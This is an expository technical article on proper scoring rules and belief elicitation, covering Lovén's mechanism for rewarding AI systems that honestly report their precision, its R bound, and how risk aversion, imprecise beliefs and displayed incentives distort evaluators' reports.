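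Suppose the principal wants to send doubtful answers to an expert, and asks evaluators only whether they are sure, without asking if they think the answer is right or wrong. Evaluators who give the answer a 10% or a 90% chance of being right should both say "sure". If "sure" is the best report for both, it is also a best report for someone who believes 50%, because that person's expected payment from any report is the average of what the other two would expect from it. So no payment rule can make "unsure" strictly better for exactly the evaluators who are unsure. In general, the beliefs that share a correct report must form a convex set, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. For a single probability, that set is an interval.

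*Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) notes that the same obstacle rules out paying directly for a report of the variance of a yes/no outcome. The variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at beliefs of 20% and 80% but 0.25 at 50%, halfway between them. The principal can instead ask for the probability and calculate the variance or the degree of doubt from it.

When the outcome is a number, such as a mark or the cost of a failure, the principal can usually choose among several summaries of the evaluator's belief.

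- The squared error elicits the mean.
- The absolute error elicits the median. The median of a yes/no outcome is 0 or 1, so it is no surprise that charging for absolute error makes evaluators round their probabilities.
- Uneven charges elicit other quantiles. If the evaluator loses 0.95 for each unit by which the cost exceeds the report and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short, the best report is the level that they think the cost has a 5% chance of exceeding.
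- The variance needs two reports, one of the mean and one of the mean of the square. Frongillo and Waggoner (2024), in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, describe it as having elicitation complexity 2, because that is how many elicitable numbers the principal must collect to calculate it.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in, for example, the worst 5% of cases, is a natural measure for an AI system that fails rarely but badly. A principal cannot elicit it by itself. According to Frongillo and Waggoner, Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that it can be elicited together with the quantile at which the worst cases begin. The single most likely value of a continuous quantity is even harder to elicit. Although beliefs that share it form a convex set, Heinrich proved in 2014 that no scoring rule elicits it, and later work showed that no finite number of other elicitable reports can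 recover it. When there is only a short list of categories, paying 1 for naming the right category elicits the most likely one.

Principals often ask for a range that the evaluator is 90% sure contains the answer. Frongillo and Kash show that even if the principal asks for the shortest such range, no payment rule makes the honest report the single best one for every belief. This is because a tiny change in belief can abruptly change the shortest range. In their example, which uses a 50% range, an evaluator spreads half the probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the other half between 4 and 6. The shortest range has length 1. If the evaluator moves even a tiny part of the first half to the stretch between 1 and 2, the shortest range has length 2. Expected payments change smoothly with the belief, so if reporting a range of length 2 is best after every such move, however small, it must be at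 least as good as reporting the range of length 1 before the move. A principal can instead ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles, which also enclose a 90% range.

In all these cases the principal eventually observes the quantity in question, but often a principal sees only a sample. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug company that knows a lot about how often its drug works and a regulator that can run only a few trials of its own. An AI system with an unknown success rate presents the same problem. One evaluator may be certain that the system succeeds half the time, while another thinks it is equally likely to succeed always or never. If the principal tests the system once, both evaluators expect success with probability 50%, so no payment based on that test can distinguish their beliefs. If the principal tests it twice, the first evaluator puts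 the chance of two successes at 25% and the second puts it at 50%.

One test is therefore enough to elicit the mean of the evaluator's belief about the success rate, and two are enough to elicit its variance as well. Azrieli and colleagues prove that no finite number of tests is enough to elicit the median or the most likely rate. A payment based on n tests can depend on the belief only through the averages of the first n powers of the success rate, and two beliefs with the same averages can have different medians.

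A principal can also get evaluators to answer only when they are confident without using fines. Frongillo and Kash use their theorem to rederive a mechanism that Shah and Zhou published in 2015 for online workers who may skip questions. The principal sets a confidence threshold, say 80%, and a maximum payment, say 10 dollars. Each skipped question multiplies the payment by 0.8, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker who skips one of three questions and gets the other two right receives 8 dollars. If they also attempt the third and have probability p of getting it right, they receive 10p dollars on average, so attempting it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.8. This assumes that the worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent. Shah and Zhou proved that no other mechanism gives these incentives while paying nothing to a worker whose attempted answers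 are all wrong.

### Lovén's mechanism

In the mechanism that Lovén analyses for overseeing AI systems, the report is a claimed type instead of a probability. The proof that honesty is best is similar to the one for probability reports, but it needs one extra condition.

The mechanism starts from a public reference, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. Each system has a type M, which is a number above 1. A system of type M has sharper information than the reference and uses it to make its own prediction, P_M. The likelihood ratio L_M(ω) is the probability of outcome ω under P_M divided by its probability under the reference. If the reference gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct and the system gives it 90%, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for "correct" and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for "incorrect". The average of the likelihood ratios, weighted by the reference probabilities, is always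 1.

The system claims a type M′. After seeing the outcome ω, the principal pays

L_M′(ω)^(α−1) / ‖L_M′‖^(α−1),

where ‖L‖ stands for the average of L^α under the reference, raised to the power 1/α. This is the pseudospherical rule with likelihood ratios in place of probabilities. If the reference treats a finite number of outcomes as equally likely, the two versions differ only by a constant factor.

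The average inside ‖L_M‖ must be finite for every type, so that the payment formula is well defined (integrability), and no two types can make the same prediction (identifiability).

A system of type M that claims M′ expects the average of the payment under P_M. Averaging under P_M is the same as multiplying by L_M and averaging under the reference, so the expected payment is

average of (L_M × L_M′^(α−1)) / ‖L_M′‖^(α−1).

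Hölder's inequality puts a ceiling on the average of a product. Here it gives

average of (L_M × L_M′^(α−1)) ≤ ‖L_M‖ × ‖L_M′‖^(α−1).

Dividing by ‖L_M′‖^(α−1) shows that the system can earn at most ‖L_M‖ from any claim. It earns exactly that from the honest claim, because the average of L_M × L_M^(α−1) is ‖L_M‖^α. Hölder's inequality becomes an equality only when one likelihood ratio is a constant multiple of the other. Both ratios average 1, so the constant is 1 and the two predictions are the same. Identifiability then implies that M′ = M, so the system earns strictly less from any false claim than from the truth.

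The argument works for every α above 1 and for outcomes with any number of dimensions, and it uses no distribution over types. It does assume that the system's belief is one of the predictions P_M. Lovén calls the argument classical because it applies a known strictly proper rule to a restricted set of predictions. In the terms of Frongillo and Kash's theorem, ‖L_M‖ is the convex function G. The paper's contribution is a bound on how strongly the mechanism discourages certain false claims.

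### A worked example with bell curves

Suppose the outcome is a point in a plane, such as the error in a prediction of two numbers, with a perfect prediction at the centre. The public reference is a round bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A system of type M expects a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1/M, so a system of type 2 expects errors half as large as those under the reference.

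At distance ρ from the centre, the likelihood ratio is M²·exp(−(M² − 1)ρ²/2). With α = 2, the average of its square under the reference is M⁴/(2M² − 1). A system that claims M′ therefore receives

√(2M′² − 1) · exp(−(M′² − 1)ρ²/2).

A higher claim raises the payment at the centre and makes it fall away faster with distance. Averaging over the outcomes that a system of true type M expects gives

M²·√(2M′² − 1) / (M² + M′² − 1),

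which for M = 2 is 4·√(2M′² − 1)/(M′² + 3). The table shows what a system of type 2 can expect from four claims, and what each claim pays at three distances.

| Claimed type | Pay at the centre | Pay at distance 0.5 | Pay at distance 1 | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the reference itself) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.5 | 1.871 | 1.600 | 1.001 | 1.425 |
| 2 (the truth) | 2.646 | 1.818 | 0.590 | 1.512 |
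| 3 | 4.123 | 1.517 | 0.076 | 1.374 |

Claiming 3 lowers the system's expected payment by about 0.14, and claiming 1.5 lowers it by about 0.09. Differentiating the general formula shows that the expected payment rises until M′ reaches M and falls after that, so the honest claim is best for every type. With α = 2.5, the expected payments for claims of 1.5, 2 and 3 become 1.593, 1.699 and 1.553, so the honest claim of 2 still has the highest expected payment.

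Claiming 3 pays more than the honest claim whenever the point lands within about 0.42 of the centre, which happens 30% of the time under the beliefs of a type 2 system.

Systems with better information still earn more. An honest system of type 3 earns 2.183 in expectation, but a system of type 2 cannot earn that much by claiming to be of type 3, because its outcomes fall too far from the centre too often.

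Both conditions hold here. The likelihood ratio of a type above 1 never exceeds M², so the averages are finite. They would not be finite for a system whose predictions were more than √2 times as spread out as the reference. Identifiability holds because different types expect different spreads. It would fail if the principal recorded the point's direction from the centre but not its distance, because every type would then make the same prediction and every claim would earn the same payment.

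## How strongly Lovén's mechanism punishes a false claim

Hölder's inequality shows that a system loses by claiming any type other than its own, but not how much it loses from a given false claim. Lovén gives a formula for the loss from small false claims, then devotes most of the paper to a ratio called R, which comes from a separate model.

### The cost of a small false claim

For a system of type M that claims a nearby type M′, the share of its expected pay that it loses is approximately

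(α − 1)/2 × V × (M′ − M)².

V is a variance that measures how well the outcomes distinguish neighbouring types. If the claimed type rises slightly, some outcomes become more likely under the claim and others less likely. V is large when these changes vary widely across outcomes, and zero when the outcomes carry no information about the change.

More exactly, V is the variance of the slope of ln L_M(ω) as M changes. Statisticians call this slope the score function, which is unrelated to scoring rules. Its variance under the system's own prediction is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information data contain about an unknown number. Lovén takes the variance under a different distribution, formed by multiplying the reference probability of each outcome by L_M^α and rescaling the results to add up to 1. *A simple probabilistic construction yielding generalized entropies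 and divergences* (2012) describes a path of such distributions from one distribution at power 0 to another at power 1. Here the path runs from the reference to the system's prediction, and because α is above 1, Lovén's distribution lies beyond the prediction.

The formula follows from expanding the ratio of a false claim's pay to honest pay. Let x be the likelihood ratio of the claimed type divided by that of the true type, and write E for the average. The pay ratio is then E[x^(α−1)] / (E[x^α])^((α−1)/α). For a small misreport, the logarithm of the numerator contains the term (α−1)²V/2 times the squared misreport, and the logarithm of the denominator contains α(α−1)V/2 times the squared misreport. The other terms cancel, so the logarithm of the pay ratio is −(α−1)V/2 times the squared misreport.

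In the earlier bell-curve example, with α = 2 and a system of type 2, V is 16/49, or about 0.33. For a claim of 2.1, the formula therefore gives a loss of about 0.16% of the system's expected pay, and the exact loss is 0.15%. For a claim of 3, it gives 16%, far above the true loss of 9%, so the formula is useful only for claims close to the true type.

For high types in this example, V shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M², so the percentage by which a system exaggerates matters more than the absolute amount. Exaggerating by 5% costs a system of type 2 about 0.16% of its pay and a system of type 10 about 0.13%. Raising the power α does little to increase the penalty, because a higher power also reduces V. For type 2, the coefficient on the squared misreport is 0.163 at α = 2, 0.166 at α = 2.5 and 0.125 at α = 5.

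### The annular model and the ratio R

The formula above holds for any number d of scored dimensions, which are the separate quantities in the outcome that the principal scores. The bell-curve example has two. Lovén's other result applies to a more specific setting, the annular model, named after the ring between two concentric circles. In this model the system claims a region of competence, and Lovén studies misreports that change its claimed precision proportionally, such as overstating it by 10%.

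Two terms determine how sharply the expected score curves as the system moves away from honesty in this way. A stabilising term pulls the best report toward the truth, and a destabilising term counteracts it. R is the destabilising term divided by the stabilising one, so an R of 0.7 means that the destabilising term cancels 70% of the stabilising term and leaves a margin of 30%. Lovén uses the name "True-KL0" for the property that R stays below 1 for every type, and studies it for powers α between d and d + 1.

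In symbols,

R = α/(d − 1) × I_L / I_R,

where the two integrals are

I_L = ∫ (B(x)/(x^α − 1))² σ² w(x) dx

I_R = ∫ D(x) w(x) dx.

Both run from x = (M + 1)/(M − 1) to infinity, and their ingredients are

- σ² = M² − ((x + 1)/(x − 1))²
- w(x) = σ^(d−2) / ((x^α − 1)(x − 1)^α)
- B(x) = x^(2α−2) − (α − 1)x^α + (α − 1)x^(α−2) − 1
- D(x) = (x^(α−1) + 1)² + (α − 1)x^(α−2)(x + 1)².

With four dimensions, a power just below 5 and a system of type 5.75, I_L is about 44% of I_R. Multiplying this ratio by α/(d − 1), which is about 5/3, gives R ≈ 0.73. This is roughly the highest value that R reaches with four or fewer dimensions.

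### The limit at five dimensions

Lovén's main result is that R never exceeds 0.7324 when the principal scores two, three or four dimensions, for any type and any power between d and d + 1. This bound does not hold for more than four dimensions.

| Dimensions scored | Largest values of R | Does R stay below 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.088 at α = 2.95 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.318 at α = 3.95 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.703 at α = 4.95 | Yes |
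| 5 | 0.730 at α = 5.1, 0.956 at 5.5, 1.284 at 6 | Up to α = 5.5718, but not from 5.5750 |
| 6 | 1.231 at α = 6.01, rising to about 1.99 near 7 | At no sampled power |
| 7 | 1.939 at α = 7.01, rising to about 2.86 near 8 | At no sampled power |

The entries for two to four dimensions are the largest values found on a grid of test points, so they are slightly below the true maximum. In each row, R is largest for a type of about 6 and close to zero for systems that barely improve on the reference and for extremely well-informed ones.

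With five dimensions, the principal can keep R below 1 by choosing a low enough power, but none of the powers Lovén tried kept R below 1 with six or seven.

### How the proof works

The integrals are awkward because the type M appears in the limits of integration and in several places inside them. Lovén replaces x with y = (x + 1)/(x − 1), which turns the first integral into

I_L = ∫₁^M F(y) (M² − y²)^(d/2) dy.

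The function F does not depend on M, so the type now appears only in the upper limit and the factor M² − y². The same substitution simplifies I_R. Lovén uses these forms for the calculations and for some of the bounds on high types.

Lovén also uses the new form of I_L to show that I_L is log-concave in M, meaning that its logarithm curves downward. This step uses Prékopa's 1973 theorem that if a function of two variables is log-concave in both together, integrating over one of them leaves a log-concave function of the other. In their review *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014), Saumard and Wellner call the theorem a "center piece of the entire theory" and note that several mathematicians proved it independently at about the same time.

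The factor M² − y² meets the theorem's condition because its logarithm is ln(M − y) + ln(M + y), and both terms curve downward. The logarithm of F may curve upward, but by no more than d/(M² + y²). With three or four dimensions, this bound holds for lower types but fails for some higher ones. For those, Lovén relies on numerical calculation and on approximations for large M. The two-dimensional case has a direct algebraic proof with a small computer check.

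Economists know log-concavity from a different use. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (2025) relates the fact that integration preserves log-concavity to conditions in mechanism design such as the monotone hazard rate. That condition restricts how types are distributed, and Lovén does not need it.

The bound of 0.7324 does not depend on log-concavity, although the paper's title refers to Prékopa. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, the bound rested on the claim that R must rise to a single peak and then fall because I_L and I_R are both log-concave. That does not follow, because ln R is the difference between two concave functions, and such a difference can curve either way. The July version withdraws the argument, treats the single peak as a pattern seen in calculations, and proves the bound by dividing the types into three ranges.

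For types up to 1.001, comparing the two integrals point by point shows that R is at most about 1.5(M − 1)³, which is less than two billionths.

For types from 1.001 to 20, Lovén calculates R at 510 points, using 17 types, three numbers of dimensions and ten powers for each number of dimensions. The largest value is 0.70316. To cover the types between grid points, Lovén uses the values at both ends and the middle of each interval, so every type is within a quarter of an interval of a calculated value. Estimates of how fast R can change over that distance give an upper bound of 0.70517. The powers are 0.1 apart, so every power is within 0.05 of a calculated one. R changes by at most 0.5432 per unit of power, so covering the powers in between adds 0.0272 and raises the bound to just under 0.7324.

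For types above 20, Lovén combines calculations with formulas that bound the tail. With three or four dimensions, R stays below 0.27 in the calculations, which run up to a type of 21,000, and a formula bounds it below 0.111 for higher types. Two dimensions need separate treatment because the peak moves to higher types as the power approaches 2, from about 29 at a power of 2.05 to about 75 at 2.01. For powers up to 2.15, Lovén proves by hand that R is at most 0.69. The true maximum is about 0.002, but the looser bound is enough and is easy to check. For the remaining powers, calculation and a tail formula give a bound of 0.7323.

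### What is proved, computed and conjectured

Lovén uses ordinary mathematical proofs to show that honesty is a dominant strategy and to establish the formula for small misreports, the bounds for the lowest types, and the bounds for two dimensions with powers up to 2.15.

The overall bound of 0.7324 rests on what Lovén calls semi-rigorous numerical certificates. The software calculates the integrals to 30 or more digits, but it estimates its error instead of guaranteeing that the true value lies within a stated interval. It also checks how fast R changes only at selected points, so R could change faster between them. Lovén acknowledges that this is not a computer-assisted proof in the strict sense. Still, R would have to be more than a third larger than calculated to reach 1, so the property is very unlikely to fail for two to four dimensions.

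The calculations for five dimensions have much less room for error. At a power of 5.5718 the peak of R is 0.99959, and at 5.5750 it is 1.00157. Lovén extends the results to the powers between grid points on either side of this interval, but leaves open what happens inside it. For six and seven dimensions, Lovén samples 42 powers and gives no argument for the powers between them, so failure at every power is a conjecture, as is failure in all higher dimensions. Lovén also conjectures that substitutions like the one for y exist for other families of scoring rules.

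### What a designer can take from R

Honesty remains the best strategy when R is above 1, because the proof by Hölder's inequality does not depend on R. However, a margin in the annular model disappears at the boundary.

The July version interprets R only as a comparison of curvatures. The May version wrongly equated R with the share of expected pay that a system loses by claiming a false type, and concluded that a system loses the same share whichever false type it claims. In the bell-curve example, a system of type 2 loses more by claiming 3 than by claiming 1.5.

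The integrals in R come from the annular model, not from the general family of predictions for which Lovén proves that honesty is best, so the boundary at five dimensions may not apply to evaluators who make other kinds of predictions. When the predictions are bell curves, scoring more dimensions strengthens the penalty for small lies. For a system of type 2 and a power halfway between d and d + 1, the number that multiplies the squared misreport is 0.17 with two dimensions, 0.27 with four and 0.31 with six. The penalty is therefore almost twice as strong with six dimensions as with two. R is above 1 at every sampled power with six dimensions and below 0.09 with two.

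Even within the annular model, R covers only proportional changes in claimed precision, so a low value does not show how strongly the mechanism discourages a system from misstating its region of competence in other ways.

Lovén advises principals who score six or more dimensions to combine them into at most five, or to use a different family of rules. This advice is reasonable for a principal who has grounds to think the annular model fits and wants the margin it describes. Otherwise, discarding informative measurements to reduce R could weaken the incentive to be honest.

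The formula for small misreports is more useful for setting payments because a principal can calculate V for the predictions that evaluators actually make. In the bell-curve example, a system of type 2 would lose one dollar by claiming 2.1 if honest reporting earned it about 650 dollars per item.

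## What the guarantee assumes about beliefs and wishes

The proofs so far assume an evaluator who holds one exact probability and wants to maximize expected pay. Real evaluators can differ from this in several ways, some much easier to correct for than others.

The guarantee requires no prior over types and no common prior, so the principal and the evaluator can start from different beliefs. The evaluator's belief does not have to be accurate either. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure of every answer in a batch, but only 60% of them are correct. Under the Brier rule, the evaluator expects 0.91 of the stake per answer and receives 0.67 on average. Reporting 60% would have earned 0.76 on average. But an evaluator who believes 90% expects only 0.82 from reporting 60%, so reporting 90% still maximizes the expected payment under that belief.

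### One exact probability

People often cannot settle on a single probability. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) give the example of a forecaster who can say only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. They call such a belief imprecise and represent it by a set of probabilities.

Suppose an evaluator thinks the chance that an answer is correct is between 60% and 80%, and can't narrow it further. Under the Brier rule, a report of 60% has an expected payment of 0.76 if the chance is really 60% and 0.80 if it is 80%. A report of 80% has expected payments of 0.72 and 0.84 in the same two cases. Neither report is better in both cases, so the evaluator has no clear reason to prefer one. The rule does discourage reports outside the range, because the nearest end of the range has a higher expected payment at every probability the evaluator considers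 possible. The principal therefore gets a number from within the range but does not learn how wide the range is, even though a wide range may be the best reason to ask for a second opinion.

Paying evaluators to report the range itself does not work. Singh and colleagues call a payment rule for ranges proper if, at every probability in the evaluator's range, the honest range has an expected payment at least as high as any other report. They prove that any such rule must pay the same for all reports. An evaluator who has no idea whether an answer is correct has an honest range of 0% to 100%. Because that range includes both 0% and 100%, reporting it must pay at least as much as any other report when the answer is correct, and also when it is incorrect. For an evaluator who believes the probability is exactly 70%, reporting 70% must pay at least as much on average as reporting the full range.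 But it cannot pay more in either case, so it must pay the same in both. The same argument applies to every other report short of certainty.

Several philosophers and statisticians had reached similar results, starting with Seidenfeld and colleagues in 2012. Singh and colleagues get around these results by randomizing the score. In a simple version for yes/no questions, the evaluator reports a low and a high probability. The principal then draws a random weight, uses it to average the two, and pays the Brier score of the result. The evaluator knows how the principal will draw the weight but not which weight will come up. If the principal always took the midpoint, a range of 60% to 80% would earn the same as an exact 70%. With a random weight, an evaluator whose range is 60% to 80% loses about 0.003 of the stake by claiming an exact 70%.

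That figure assumes that the evaluator applies the principal's random weight to their own range when working out what to expect. An evaluator who instead uses the midpoint of their range does best by reporting exactly 70%, and the principal again learns nothing about the range's width. The repair therefore no longer assumes that evaluators have a single probability, but it does assume a particular way of forming expectations without one.

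Beliefs can also be incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability. An evaluator might give an answer a 70% chance of being correct and, when asked separately, a 40% chance of being incorrect. If the principal pays a Brier score for each report, the two payments add up to 1.75 if the answer is correct and 1.15 if it is not. In either case, reporting both beliefs honestly earns the evaluator 0.005 less than reporting 65% and 35%. The principal can avoid the conflict by asking only one question, but the probability of correctness then depends on which question it is. Asking about correctness yields 70%, while asking about error implies 60%.

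### A belief that the report can express

Many payment schemes restrict what evaluators can report. If an evaluator's belief is not among the permitted reports, the best report is the permitted one with the smallest Bregman loss.

Suppose evaluators must report 10%, 50% or 90%. Under the Brier rule, an evaluator who believes the probability is 72% reports 90%, the closest option. Under the logarithmic rule, the same evaluator reports 50%, because that rule penalizes overconfidence more heavily, and reporting 90% is worthwhile only for beliefs above about 73%. *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's lecture notes on experimental economics, gives a theorem that when the options are evenly spaced, the Brier rule and its rescaled versions are the only proper rules under which evaluators always choose the option closest to their belief. This is a good reason to use the Brier rule with a short list of options.

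The problem is harder to notice when the report is a claimed type. In the mechanism that Lovén analyses, a system can claim only how much sharper its information is than the public reference. In the bell-curve example with a power of 2, a system of type 2 expects errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 around the centre. Another system might expect the same spread around a point half a unit away from the centre. No type describes this belief, so the system has no true claim to make. Its expected payment is highest when it claims a type of about 1.59, so the principal will conclude that its information is less sharp than it is, even though the system has not lied.

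The principal can fix this by allowing a wider choice of reports, such as a centre as well as a spread, or a complete probability distribution. The principal can also compare the outcomes with the claimed type. Errors that cluster to one side would show that the list of types is incomplete.

### Wanting the most expected pay

An evaluator who maximises expected pay is indifferent between 50 dollars for certain and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Most people would take the 50 dollars, a preference called risk aversion. Economists describe it with a utility function, which specifies how much each amount of money is worth to the person receiving it. If utility is the square root of the amount, for example, four times as much money is worth only twice as much to that person.

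Suppose an evaluator with square-root utility has no other money at stake and believes that an answer is 70% likely to be correct. Under the Brier rule, the evaluator chooses r to maximise

0.7 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.3 × √(1 − r²).

An honest report of 0.70 gives an expected utility of 0.8820, and a report of 0.65 gives 0.8837. Expected utility is highest at a report of about 0.653. Moving from 0.70 to 0.65 lowers the payment for a correct answer from 0.91 to 0.88 but raises the payment for an incorrect one from 0.51 to 0.58. The evaluator gives up 0.0025 of the stake in expected money to make the two payments more equal.

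The same person reports 58% when they believe 60%, 83% when they believe 90%, and 96% when they believe 99%. They report their actual belief only when it is 50%, because the two payments are then already equal.

A general formula covers all smooth, strictly proper rules for yes/no questions. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. An evaluator with any smooth, risk-averse utility function reports

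reported odds = true odds × (worth of an extra dollar if the answer is correct) / (worth of an extra dollar if it is not).

In the example, the true odds that the answer is correct are 7 to 3, or 2.33. At the evaluator's best report, an extra dollar is worth about 0.81 times as much when the answer is correct as when it is incorrect, because the evaluator already has more money when it is correct. This lowers the reported odds to 1.88, a probability of 65%.

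One remedy, which Healy credits to Savage's 1971 paper, is to keep payments small, because a utility curve is almost straight over small amounts. An evaluator with 100 dollars of other money and a one-dollar stake reports a 70% belief as 69.96%. But a smaller stake also means the evaluator loses less money by exaggerating. For a five-point exaggeration to cost a dollar, the stake must be 400 dollars, and the same evaluator then reports 66%.

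Another remedy is to measure each evaluator's attitude to risk and correct for it, as Offerman and colleagues did in 2009. A principal who knew an evaluator had square-root utility could correct a report of 65% to 70%. This requires a separate set of questions for every evaluator, and any error in the measurement leads to an error in the corrected probability.

### Paying in lottery tickets

Savage also suggested paying in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. Hossain and Okui developed this idea in 2013 as the binarized scoring rule. The principal fixes a prize, say 8 dollars, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The evaluator wins if the squared error of the report is below that number, so the Brier score becomes the probability of winning. A report of 70% gives a 91% chance of the prize if the answer is correct and a 51% chance if it is not.

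The evaluator now receives either 8 dollars or nothing. A higher chance of the 8 dollars is better however someone feels about risk, so the shape of the utility curve no longer matters. An evaluator who believes 70% has a 0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 51% = 79% chance of winning by reporting 70%, and a lower chance with any other report.

Hossain and Okui tested this rule and the ordinary cash version on the same people, in tasks where the researchers knew the true probabilities, and the lottery version did better. In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) gave each version to a different group, and the lottery version also did better.

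The calculation that leads to 79% assumes that the evaluator combines two kinds of uncertainty, their own belief about the answer and the stated chances in the lottery, and cares only about the combined probability. Healy calls this subjective-objective reduction. It is a weaker assumption than that people maximise expected money, but Healy describes the experimental evidence for it as mostly negative outside scoring-rule experiments. Healy also shows that the assumption is unavoidable here, because if people do not combine the probabilities in this way, some rescaled version of the lottery-paid Brier rule will reward them for misreporting.

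### Karni's mechanism

A mechanism that Karni published in 2009 requires weaker assumptions. The evaluator reports a probability r that the AI's answer is correct, and the principal then draws a number z at random between 0% and 100%. If z is at or below r, the evaluator receives a bet that pays a prize if the answer is correct. If z is above r, the evaluator receives a lottery ticket that pays the same prize with probability z.

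Suppose an evaluator who believes 70% reports 80%. If the principal draws 40%, the evaluator gets the bet on the answer, and if the draw is 90%, they get the lottery ticket. An honest report would have given the same result in both cases. The exaggeration matters only for draws between 70% and 80%. If the draw is 75%, the evaluator gets a bet they think has a 70% chance of winning, when an honest report would have given them a ticket with a 75% chance. Similarly, an evaluator who understates the probability will, for some draws, get a ticket that is worse than the bet.

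So whatever number the principal draws, the honest report gives the evaluator whichever of the two options they prefer, and in this sense honesty is dominant in Karni's mechanism. The random number corresponds to the highest rival bid in a second-price auction. As with a scoring rule, a different report may still prove better once the truth about the answer is known.

Experimenters often present the mechanism as a list of 100 rows. Each row offers a choice between the bet and a ticket, whose chance of winning rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The evaluator names the row at which they would switch from the bet to the ticket, and the principal picks a row at random and carries out the evaluator's choice for that row. The general method is called BDM, after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. Healy's *Explaining the BDM* notes that it works for anyone who never chooses a dominated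 gamble. In the list, that means someone who never accepts a worse option on some rows without getting a better one on others.

Healy and Kagel compare the two repairs formally in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. If people combine probabilities well enough for every rescaled version of the lottery-paid Brier rule to work, the price list works too, but the reverse does not hold. The price list also works for people who treat small chances as larger than they are, as long as they distort their own beliefs and the stated chances in the same way.

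The disadvantage is a weaker penalty for false reports. If someone who believes p reports r instead, their overall chance of winning falls by (p − r)²/2, half as much as under the lottery-paid Brier rule. With an 8-dollar prize, exaggerating by ten points costs 4 cents on average instead of 8. Healy and Leo have proposed a list with three options in each row: a bet on one outcome, a bet on the other, and a ticket. This list restores the full penalty under the same weak assumption by leaving out the rows below 50%, where one of the two bets is always at least as good as the ticket.

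### No other stake in the outcome

Neither repair helps if the outcome itself changes how much the pay is worth to the evaluator. Kadane and Winkler examined this problem in 1988 for several ways of eliciting probabilities, including scoring rules and lotteries. They showed that an expert's stakes in an event can distort the stated probability, even if those stakes are unrelated to the payment for the report.

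Suppose the evaluator with square-root utility works for the company that built the AI system and will receive a 30-dollar bonus if the answer proves correct. The principal pays a Brier score with a 10-dollar stake. If the evaluator is 70% confident that the answer is correct, the bonus lowers their best report from 65% to about 51%. If the answer is wrong, they get no bonus and value each extra dollar more, so they lower their report to earn more from the score in that case.

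Replacing the cash with lottery tickets for a 10-dollar prize moves the best report further from the evaluator's belief, down to 38%, because the prize is worth about a quarter as much to the evaluator when it comes on top of the bonus. Karni's mechanism gives the same 38%, because its bet on the answer pays out when the evaluator also gets the bonus and so needs the money least.

An evaluator who maximises expected money would ignore the bonus, since it depends on the outcome and not on the report. Hoping that an answer is correct does not distort the report either, as long as the hope does not change how much the evaluator values the pay. But a benefit that depends on the report itself, such as permission to act, can tempt even an evaluator who is indifferent to risk to misreport.

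The surest solution is to choose evaluators who have no stake in the answer. If that is impossible and the stake is a known sum of money, the principal can offset it with a payment. In the example, promising the evaluator 30 dollars if the answer proves wrong would leave them equally well off either way, apart from the score. The honest report would then be best again with lottery tickets or Karni's mechanism. But principals rarely know an evaluator's other interests this precisely, and they cannot offset an interest such as professional reputation with a payment.

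### Understanding the rule and trusting it

A payment rule can influence evaluators only through what they think it does. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people report more honestly when they know the details of the lottery-paid Brier rule.

Each version of the experiment had about 60 participants, all students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the computer chose a red or a blue urn at random. Participants knew the chance of red, for example 8 in 10, and first had to report how likely it was that the computer had chosen the red urn. An honest participant who understood the question only had to repeat the number on the screen. Later guesses in each round were harder because participants had seen balls drawn from the urn. In every version, participants read in the instructions that their most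 accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the 8-dollar prize.

In one version, the screen also showed the chance of winning for each possible report, both if the urn was red and if it was blue. Another version added a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third showed none of these figures. In a fourth, participants started without the figures, but at the end of each round they saw the chances they had earned. The table gives the percentage of first guesses that differed from the number on the screen.

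| Version | All rounds | True chance 50% | True chance 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| Figures and calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 |
| No figures | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 |
| Feedback only, first two rounds | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| Feedback only, last two rounds | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 |

Showing people the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. The increase came almost entirely from rounds in which the true chance was not 50%, and many of the false reports moved toward 50%. The average false report was off by about 17 points. Half of the participants who did not see the incentives were honest in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who did.

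The figures may explain why. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80% but reports 70% lowers their chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Giving up 5 points to gain 15 looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. Overall, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point. One participant explained sticking to 50% by writing that "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

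Risk aversion does not explain the pattern, because people's measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the false reports away from 50% came from failing to combine the two chances, and another 37% from some other aspect of the incentives. The rest occurred even without the figures. When the researchers dropped the belief question and asked people to choose directly among the pairs of chances, most still did not choose the pair with the best overall chance.

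A different proper rule would not remove the temptation. Healy and Kagel point out that this trade is the same under every smooth rule that makes 80% the best report for someone who believes 80%. Moving the report slightly from 80% toward 50% raises the payment in the unlikely case four times as fast as it lowers the payment in the likely case.

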